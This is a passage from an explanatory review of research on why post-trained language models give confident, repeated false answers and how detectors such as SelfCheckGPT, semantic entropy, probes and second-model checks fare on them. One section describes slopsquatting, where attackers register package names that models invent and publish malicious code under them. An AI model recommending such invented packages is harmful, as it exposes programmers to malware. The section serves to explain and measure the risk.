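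Pretraining does not explicitly train a model to be calibrated over meanings, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked for a reason why this calibration emerges. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely meaning across a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Making every phrasing of that meaning a little less likely, until their combined probability is 60%, would lower the average training loss from 0.696 to 0.673, counting only the part that depends on whether the meaning is right. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

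The proof does not show that pretraining finds these adjustments. To make one, the model has to anticipate what its answer will mean before it produces the first token. The researchers therefore trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were poorly calibrated, as this explanation implies. However, they were underconfident, which is the safer kind of error. Their most common answer was usually right even though many samples disagreed with it.

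Objectives that maximise reward do not penalise overconfidence in this way, and many of the tuned models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO. This fits the argument, but a single series of models cannot establish that DPO generally worsens calibration. An overconfident model can also still give different answers across samples. If a model gives the same answer in 80% of samples, but such answers are right 60% of the time, it is overconfident, yet ten samples would usually include some disagreement.

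### Confident errors before and after tuning

Huang and colleagues, whose DPO experiments appear in the previous section, also compared five base models with their tuned versions. They asked the same 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which is built from a database of facts about people, places and works, and the rest came from the trivia set TriviaQA. The models answered with greedy decoding, and the threshold for a confident error was again 95%.

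| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share of confident answers that were wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% | 11% |
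| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% | 23% |

The increase is partly because the tuned models were confident more often, including when they were right. The last two columns account for this. When the base models gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were wrong less than 5% of the time, which agrees with the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found. At the same level of confidence, the tuned models were wrong 10% to 25% of the time. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

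To see whether the errors were stable, the researchers asked the tuned models the same questions again and drew ten samples at temperature 0.7. They report that Mistral-7B repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of its confident errors, and Qwen3-8B for 72.3%. At temperature 1, the figures fell to 44.1% and 49.5%. Most of the new answers were also wrong, since the correct one appeared in only 12.4% of Mistral's samples and 10.8% of Qwen's, but the disagreement between samples would at least have warned a user.

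The meaning of the 68.4% figure is less clear. If it is the share of errors that all ten samples repeated, all the variety in the answers must come from the other 31.6%. The reported average entropy of 0.782, if it is in nats, would then require those errors to average 2.47 nats, but ten samples can have at most 2.30. If the figure is the average share of samples that repeated the error, the 44% result at temperature 1 is too low, because a four-token answer with token probabilities of 95% should appear in at least 81% of samples. The experiment is good evidence that confident errors often recur, but not that two-thirds of them would recur in all ten samples.

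The number of confident errors is also uncertain, because the paper's tables disagree. Qwen3-8B's count rises from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in another, so the increase is either 35-fold or 10-fold. In the main results, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but in a breakdown by question set, tuning raises it from 29% to 38% on PopQA and from 45% to 60% on TriviaQA. Confident errors rise at least tenfold in each of these comparisons when the tuned models use their chat format, so the evidence that they increase is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

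To test whether the chat format itself causes the confidence, the researchers also gave the tuned models a plain prompt containing only "Q:", the question and "A:".

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

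Without the chat format, the tuned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the format cannot explain the whole increase. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4 to 6 times, which leaves out Mistral.) Huang and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the increase to the changed weights, but their own counts do not support this, because removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral and most of it in the other two models. The comparison is also imperfect, since the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the plain prompt lacked.

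The errors do not seem to be near misses, at least for obscure subjects. When Mistral-7B made a confident error on PopQA, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 42 among all tokens; for Qwen3-8B, it was 16. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, the median ranks were 6 and 5. The PopQA result fits the premise that the model never learned the fact. In such cases, a more varied model would mostly have produced other false answers, but the disagreement among them could have warned the user that the model was unreliable on that question.

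### Ten samples with one meaning

Huang and colleagues identified errors and then checked whether they recurred, while Liu started by measuring repetition, using the single-cluster rate. Liu grouped the TruthfulQA answers in three ways. Two gave rates of 40% and 79%, and the third gave a much lower rate. All the answers in the table came from Qwen3-14B.

| How Liu grouped the answers | Questions | Single-cluster rate |
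|---|---|---|
| Each answer must logically imply the other | 200 | 6–9% |
| Overlap in pairs of adjacent characters | 200 | 28.5% |
| Overlap in pairs of adjacent characters | 790 | 40% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 790 | 79% |

The strictest method counts two answers as different if they make the same claim but support it with different details, so it probably underestimates repetition. Embeddings can overestimate it, because two answers about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they contradict each other. The true proportion of questions to which a model gives only one distinct answer may lie between the two estimates, but Liu's data do not show where.

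Some checks on these figures raise further doubts. Liu reports that the rate based on character overlap rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required to join two answers rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The rate should fall, because a stricter requirement should split clusters. It does fall in a later experiment with embeddings, from 94% to 14% as the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so a small change in the threshold can greatly change the measured rate.

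That experiment also compared two embedding models on Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to the same 50 questions. One put all ten samples in a single cluster on 78% of the questions and the other on 92%, but the correlation between their per-question cluster counts was only 0.03. Liu treats this as independent confirmation of the overall result. The correlation may be low partly because most questions had one cluster under both models, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, these measures did not tend to identify the same questions as repetitive, as two good measures should.

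The comparison between base and tuned models is more convincing because Liu used the same questions and grouping method for both. On 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was 1% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. The average number of clusters in ten samples was 9.26 for the base version and 3.58 for the tuned version. The base model therefore gave a differently worded answer almost every time, although many of these answers may have had the same meaning.

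Tuned models from other families collapsed far less by this measure, with rates of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1% for Mistral-7B. The Mistral figure is hard to interpret because the embedding models put its answers to most questions in a single cluster. Mistral may have repeated the same claims in different words, or the embeddings may have grouped different claims together.

Answer length also has a large effect. In a test of Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate was 32% when answers were limited to 40 tokens, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. A longer answer lets the model vary its wording and supporting details more, even if the main claim stays the same. Of the 16 questions whose answers formed one cluster at 40 tokens, 5 still did at both 100 and 200. Liu also reports that the rate measured with embeddings fell from 79% to 33.5% when the limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but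 the first figure comes from Qwen3-14B and the second from Mistral-7B, so length may not be the only cause.

To find which training stage was responsible, Liu tested two series of models on 200 questions each. In the series based on Mistral-7B, no question had a single cluster in the base model, 3 did after supervised fine-tuning, and 8 did after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is the main driver. The average number of clusters supports this less clearly, because it fell by about the same amount at both stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 8.01 after DPO. In the other series, Tülu 3, only one question had a single cluster at the end of training, and the average was almost the same as in the base model.

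Huang and colleagues found that confident errors in the same Tülu 3 series rose from 63 to 852. Both results can be right. The 852 errors amount to less than 4% of the questions in Huang's study, and the models answered in about three tokens, which leaves little room for rewording. Liu's questions invite whole-sentence answers, and a test based on shared characters can miss a claim repeated in different words.

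The single-cluster rate also includes questions where the repeated answer is true. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model correctly answered all ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. A language model acting as judge marked about 45% of the answers in the main test as wrong. If errors were equally common on single-cluster questions, the 40% figure would mean that about 18% of all questions had a repeated false answer. The real share could be much lower, because a model's answers may match more often when they are right.

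### Invented software packages

Software packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name. They offer a cleaner test of repetition because a name is either in a public registry or not, and two names can be compared letter by letter. A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. If the name recurs often enough, an attacker can register it, publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. This attack is known as slopsquatting.

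In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented names appeared in every attempt.

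The *USENIX Package Hallucination Poster*, which presents the same line of research, gives somewhat different figures. An invented name recurs on the same prompt 48% of the time and returns at least once in ten attempts 60% of the time. If these figures are comparable with the 43%, the names fall into two groups, those that return almost every time and the about 40% that do not return at all. That pattern resembles the model in the middle row of the voting table, where repetition exposes the scattered errors but not the fixed ones.

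Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the main measurement with five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study does not show how often a model would repeat its own inventions. But all five models invented the same 104 names.

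The practical risk depends on whether attackers register the invented names. Churilov found that people registered only about 1% of them within six months, and registered names on an accidentally published list about as often as unpublished ones. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

### Misconceptions from pretraining

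The five models produced the same 104 package names, which is unlikely to be chance because they come from four companies with different post-training methods. The models probably learned similar naming patterns from similar text. A base model could then favour a false answer before any post-training, and repeated errors would be inherited misconceptions rather than a product of post-training. However, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names in their study were each produced by only one model, so shared patterns cannot explain most of the names.

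Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe how frequent associations could produce such errors. One of their prompts describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not" because its training text links him with relativity so often. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions in which a fact ruled out one of two similar scientists. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors despite giving the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

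Hu and colleagues also derive a formula in which the odds of the wrong answer grow with how often its association appears in pretraining. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact. The experiments used only post-trained models, so they show that frequent associations can mislead an assistant, but not that its base model would have given the same wrong answer every time.

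In Huang and colleagues' study, most of the tuned models' confident errors were not inherited from answers that the base models already gave with near certainty. Even if every confident error in the base models had survived tuning, those errors would make up only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' confident errors. This limit applies to two sets of factual questions, and misconceptions may matter more on TruthfulQA, which was built around them.

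The argument from collapse is compatible with a weaker form of inheritance. If a false association appears three times as often as the true one in the pretraining data, a base model that follows these frequencies gives the false answer 75% of the time, and the chance that ten samples all contain it is about 6%. Sharpening with an exponent of 6.7, the value in the earlier example for a β of 0.1, raises the probability of the false answer to 99.9% and the chance that all ten samples contain it to 99%. The model would then get its preference for a particular falsehood from pretraining, while post-training would determine how consistently it gives that answer.

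Researchers could separate these cases by sampling the base and tuned versions of a model on the same questions. For each false answer that the tuned model always gives, they would record how often the base model gives the same answer. A share near 100% would indicate an inherited misconception. A share of 35%, as in the four-answer example, would mean that the base model was uncertain and post-training hid the uncertainty.

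## When agreement between answers is evidence of truth

If post-training hides a model's uncertainty, it also weakens every check that looks for disagreement between samples. Agreement is evidence for an answer only to the extent that samples agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

Pr(samples agree | answer is right) / Pr(samples agree | answer is wrong)

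When samples agree, the odds that their answer is right are multiplied by the ratio of how often they agree when the model is right to how often they agree when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on half of a set of questions, and all ten samples agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. The ratio is 8, so a unanimous answer is right 89% of the time. If post-training raises the two rates to 90% and 70%, the ratio drops to 1.3, and a unanimous answer is right only 56% of the time.

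### Majority voting

In majority voting, a developer draws several samples, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method for reasoning problems under the name "self-consistency". With enough samples, the vote almost always returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large vote is almost always right, but it would almost always be wrong if the right answer stayed at 40% and one wrong answer rose to 45%.

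Many systems also treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's figures.

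| Model | Majority right, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority right on those | Majority right on the rest | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most, but their agreement was the weakest evidence of truth. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, only slightly less than the 52% error rate for all its answers.

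Many of these errors recurred for different people. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement although at most 30% of the samples were right. The figure for mini was 14%. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the errors survived some rewording, but on average only two or three people tested each question. A check with shuffled options showed that part of the agreement depended on an option's position in the list.

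For every model and prompt, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. This is probably because wrong samples have far more ways to differ when there are a thousand possible answers instead of four. Even on AIME, the correlation for GPT-4.1 was only 0.31, compared with 0.52 for mini on the same questions. Ding suspects post-training is the cause but did not test base models.

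### SelfCheckGPT

Voting needs short answers that a program can count. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the idea to whole passages in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that a model will repeat facts it has learned well, while the details it invents will vary and contradict one another. For example, after "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on one profession, but after "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many.

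The method takes a passage generated at temperature 0 and compares each of its sentences with 20 further samples drawn at temperature 1. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. The suspicion score for sentence *i* is

*S*(*i*) = (1 / *N*) Σₙ *x*ₙ

where *N* is the number of samples and *x*ₙ is 0 if sample *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it does not and 0.5 if the judgement is unclear. If 6 of 20 samples support the sentence and 14 do not, the score is 0.7. Another version uses the estimated probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. Both work on any chat model, because they need only the text of its answers.

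Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 biographies written by text-davinci-003. They checked all 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27% accurate. SelfCheckGPT detected the false sentences better than methods based on the model's token probabilities. OpenAI had trained this model with RLHF, so post-training does not always remove the disagreement between samples that such methods rely on. But a long biography of a little-known person contains dozens of details that can vary from one sample to the next. If all 20 samples repeat an invented detail, it scores 0, the same as a well-known fact.

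### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aimed to detect a narrower class of errors, which they call confabulations. These are false answers that change arbitrarily with the random choices made during sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes correctly give the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly give KRAS G12D.

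The method draws ten answers at temperature 1 and sorts them into meaning clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France, but as a reply to a question about the French capital it means the same as a full sentence. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning cluster *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_c *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*)

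The full version calculates *P*(*c*) from the token probabilities of the answers in each cluster. A simpler, discrete version instead uses the share of samples in each cluster, and it performed about as well.

Suppose five of the ten samples give one title for the obscure chemist's dissertation, three give another and two give a third. The discrete version gives

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits

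If all ten samples give the same title, they form one cluster with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. The entropy is zero whether or not the title is real, because the formula uses only the cluster probabilities.

Clustering mistakes can also cause errors. When a model answered a question about a television service's launch with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the algorithm put them in different clusters and flagged a correct answer. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the passage into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer them again. This worked better on biographies written by GPT-4 than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

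Across six chat and instruction-tuned models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The researchers conclude that arbitrary errors made up much of what these models got wrong, but say the method does not help with systematic errors. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

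### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this method misses. They generated each answer with greedy decoding, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

In tests on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) made far fewer inconsistent errors as they got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models were therefore wrong less often, but a growing share of their remaining errors could not be detected by looking for disagreement between answers.

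The low temperature adds to the agreement. Suppose a model chooses between two single-token answers, and at temperature 1 it gives the false one a probability of 80% and the other 20%. The chance that 15 samples all give the false answer is 3.5%. At temperature 0.5, the false answer's probability rises to 94%, and that chance rises to 40%. Some errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would therefore show disagreement at temperature 1. They also did not test base models, so their counts do not show how much of the repetition comes from post-training.

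The comparison of detectors paired equal numbers of each kind of error with correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and both question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Semantic entropy's low score on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from how the researchers selected those errors. If every wrong answer in a test has a semantic entropy of zero, the detector rates wrong answers as equally suspect as right answers that are also constant, and less suspect than right answers that vary. An AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that 8% of the right answers varied. The more informative results are how common these errors are and how other detectors perform on them.

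Liu's AUROC of exactly 0.500 also holds by construction, but for a different reason. It covers only questions whose ten samples all fall into one cluster, so every answer, right or wrong, has a semantic entropy of zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is then a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.500 for any model on such questions. Semantic entropy gives no information about correctness in these cases, and the single-cluster rate measures how often they occur.

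Results vary between question sets. Liu found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55 for several versions of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. Farquhar and colleagues did not design semantic entropy to detect the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. This is the most direct evidence that post-training weakens the method, but the effect is not universal. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, all tuned, and semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on each model family.

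The mix of errors might explain the difference. A detector's overall AUROC depends on the share of errors that are self-consistent. With Tan and colleagues' two scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC would be 0.79 if 21% of errors were self-consistent and 0.51 if 88% were. A share of 88% seems too high for the models Huang and colleagues tested, because confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of those models' wrong answers. The 0.51 is easier to understand if it applies only to confident errors, which were the subject of the same experiment.

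### Signals that do not depend on disagreement

Other signals lose accuracy on repeated errors, but most do not fail completely. The table gives Tan and colleagues' AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | Ten samples |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | Token probabilities from one answer |
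| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | One more call, with token probabilities |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 | Hidden states and graded answers |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 | Hidden states and graded answers from the same source |

Token probabilities can reveal small differences that ten samples miss. If a model gives one false date a probability of 99% and another 99.99%, ten samples will usually be unanimous in both cases. Liu uses token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distributions in one greedy answer. It had an AUROC of 0.603 on the single-cluster questions, where semantic entropy can only score 0.500. Token entropy requires almost no extra computation, but the model's provider must make token probabilities available.

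An average AUROC of 0.603 is only slightly better than guessing. In 12 of the 24 TruthfulQA categories that Liu compared, token entropy did worse than guessing because it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Its AUROC was 0.395 in those categories and 0.658 in the other 12. A developer who did not know which kind of question a user had asked could not tell whether low entropy suggested a right answer or a wrong one.

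Token entropy did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an AUROC of 0.724. When Qwen3-14B answered only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. However, answer length was an even better signal on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.849, and combining it with entropy did not improve it. Errors in a long calculation often leave signs of difficulty, which may be absent when a model recalls a short false claim.

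P(True) is a confidence score equal to the probability a model assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether its own answer is true. In Tan and colleagues' tests, its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. To detect these errors, the model has to classify as false an answer that it also rates as the most likely one.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is wrong from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute while processing text. Tan and colleagues trained one on the hidden state at the last token of each answer. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different sets. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on hidden states got worse on unfamiliar data. Probes need graded answers for training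 and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to users of closed models.

Liu cites two other detectors of this kind with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.899, but those scores are for errors in general. Tan and colleagues' results suggest the scores would be lower for repeated errors alone.

The success of probes seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states give no early warning of an error. They converted the hidden state at each layer of Mistral-7B into next-token probabilities. In confident answers, the model settled on its final token only in the last 15% of its layers, and the probabilities followed almost the same path for right and wrong answers. But this technique shows only which token is most likely at each layer. A trained probe can use any pattern in the hidden state, including one that hardly affects the next token.

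Huang and colleagues also tried five defences that leave the model's weights unchanged: a cautionary prompt, a request to reconsider, voting, a decoding method that contrasts layers, and a limit on entropy. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. They defined confident errors as errors with high token probability, so a limit on entropy was bound to miss most of them.

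### Evidence from outside the model

A search result or database entry does not come from the model's weights, so it can expose a repeated falsehood. In the previous section's example, a registry lookup shows that the invented software package does not exist, however often it appears in the samples.

For ordinary facts, the check needs a relevant source and a reliable way to compare it with the answer. Liu used a small language model to test whether TruthfulQA's own correct answers, which would not be available in real use, supported what Qwen3-14B had written. The AUROC was 0.582 over the whole benchmark and 0.678 in the categories where token entropy was misleading. The comparison step was evidently weak, since the check missed many errors even with the correct answers available. Results could be worse if a search engine found the wrong page, or better with a stronger comparison model.

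Outside evidence can also prevent errors. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, giving the model retrieved passages raised the average word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.12 to 0.78. Token entropy was no better than chance at identifying which questions needed retrieval (AUROC 0.485), so a system that searches only when the model seems uncertain would skip many of them.

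Checking an answer against a source doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the source has to cover the subject. Manakul and colleagues cited this limit as a reason to build a method that doesn't use a database. A university library catalogue might confirm or refute the title of the obscure dissertation, but a general encyclopedia that never mentions the chemist could not.

### Whether a second model helps

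A second model is easier to find than a reliable source on every subject, and it may not share the first model's gaps in knowledge. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this difference in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe examines the verifier's hidden states. The combined score is

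score = (1 − λ) × *s*₁ + λ × *s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores from the first model's probe and the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight chosen on separate data. On Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. It rose in all the other tests too, to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set.

Not all of this improvement comes from using a different model. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where its own probe scored 0.825.

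| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small verifiers scored lower than the first model's own probe but still improved the combination, so they added some new information. The large verifiers were almost as good alone as in combination. Most of the largest gains therefore came from using a stronger model, and the choice of model family mattered less.

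Other studies found that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

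The chance figures are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the errors and the others 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 54% of the time. A question's wording could therefore produce much of the agreement without any special similarity between the models. Either way, a user who compares their answers sees two models give the same false answer.

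Shared errors also distort automated grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because some of their wrong answers matched the key. In Ding's exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether a second model from another family catches more errors. They gave 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, fixed claims to judge as true or false. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

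*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each of two models accepts 20% of the false claims, both accept 9.8% when their correlation ρ is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. The researchers found these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, using probes to read the models' judgements. The reduction is small because both models would accept 4% of the false claims even if ρ were zero. The measured shares were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

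Using probes instead of the models' yes-or-no outputs reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

The researchers also describe a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the truth. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their outputs, depending on the dataset.

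### Why the studies disagree about shared errors

The studies use different tasks and count different things as shared.

| Study | Task | What counts as similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Short answers to factual questions | The second model consistently repeats the first model's false answer | 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple choice | The same wrong option, when both models are wrong | 42% and 60% |
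| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging fixed claims | Both models accept the same false claim | About 9% of false claims |
| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended requests | Similar embeddings | Average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 |
| *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* | Long conversations between models | Little change in meaning over time or between runs | No reliable gain from mixing model families |

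The last two studies provide little evidence about factual errors. Jiang and colleagues used requests with no single right answer, so similar replies need not be wrong. Their lowest similarity scores are also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found when replies to the same prompt contained different ideas. In the multi-model conversations, each model read what the others had written, so the results do not show what happens when two models answer separately. They do give reason to doubt that discussion will restore variety.

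The figures from Tan and Kim are compatible because they have different denominators. Kim and colleagues start with questions that both models get wrong. Tan and colleagues start with one model's errors, many of which the other model may not make, and count only those where the other model consistently repeats the same answer. Suppose the second model gets 40% of these questions wrong, gives the same false answer as the first in 60% of those cases, and repeats it in every sample in 40% of the cases where the answers match. The overlap is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6%. These rates are invented, but they show that two models can give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss and still have an overlap of less than 10%.

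In practice, agreement between two models is weaker evidence of truth when one judges the other's answer than when each writes its own. Two models that each invent a dissertation title will often disagree, because there are countless possible titles. A model that is shown the other's title can only accept or reject it, and it may accept a plausible title that it would never have written itself. In Gorbett and colleagues' comparison of models from different families, a model accepted about 21% of the false claims on average, and both models in a pair accepted 8.9%. When one model accepted a false claim, the other therefore accepted it roughly 43% of the time.

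Agreement between two models can be stronger evidence of truth when the second model answers the question without seeing the first model's answer. Suppose the first model repeats a right answer on 70 of 100 questions and a false one on 30. If the second model, asked separately, gives the same answer on 70% of the first group and 24% of the second, the models agree on 49 true answers and about 7 false ones, so 87% of the agreed answers are right. If it instead sees the first model's answers and accepts 80% of the true ones and 43% of the false ones, only 81% of the accepted answers are right. However, asking separately leaves 21 true answers unconfirmed instead of 14.

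## Reducing collapse by changing the prompt or the sampling

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change the prompt or how the software picks tokens. Either change can restore much of the variety that post-training removes from jokes, stories and lists. There is much less evidence that these changes reduce repeated false claims, because most tests used requests with many good answers.

### Verbalized Sampling

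Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, also designed a prompt to counter it. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, has three steps:

1. The user asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. The model writes all the answers and probabilities in a single reply.
3. The user's software draws one answer at random according to the stated probabilities.

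The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below a set limit, such as 10%, which pushes the model towards less typical ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that different kinds of request collapse to different modes. Suppose a base model tells joke A 50% of the time, joke B 30% and joke C 20%, and post-training has collapsed it so completely that it always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A request for one joke then always produces A. A request for three jokes always produces the same list, and picking from that list uniformly at random gives each joke a third of the time. A request for three jokes with their probabilities also produces a fixed reply, but if that reply gives 50%, 30% and 20%, picking a joke at random with those probabilities reproduces the base model's distribution.

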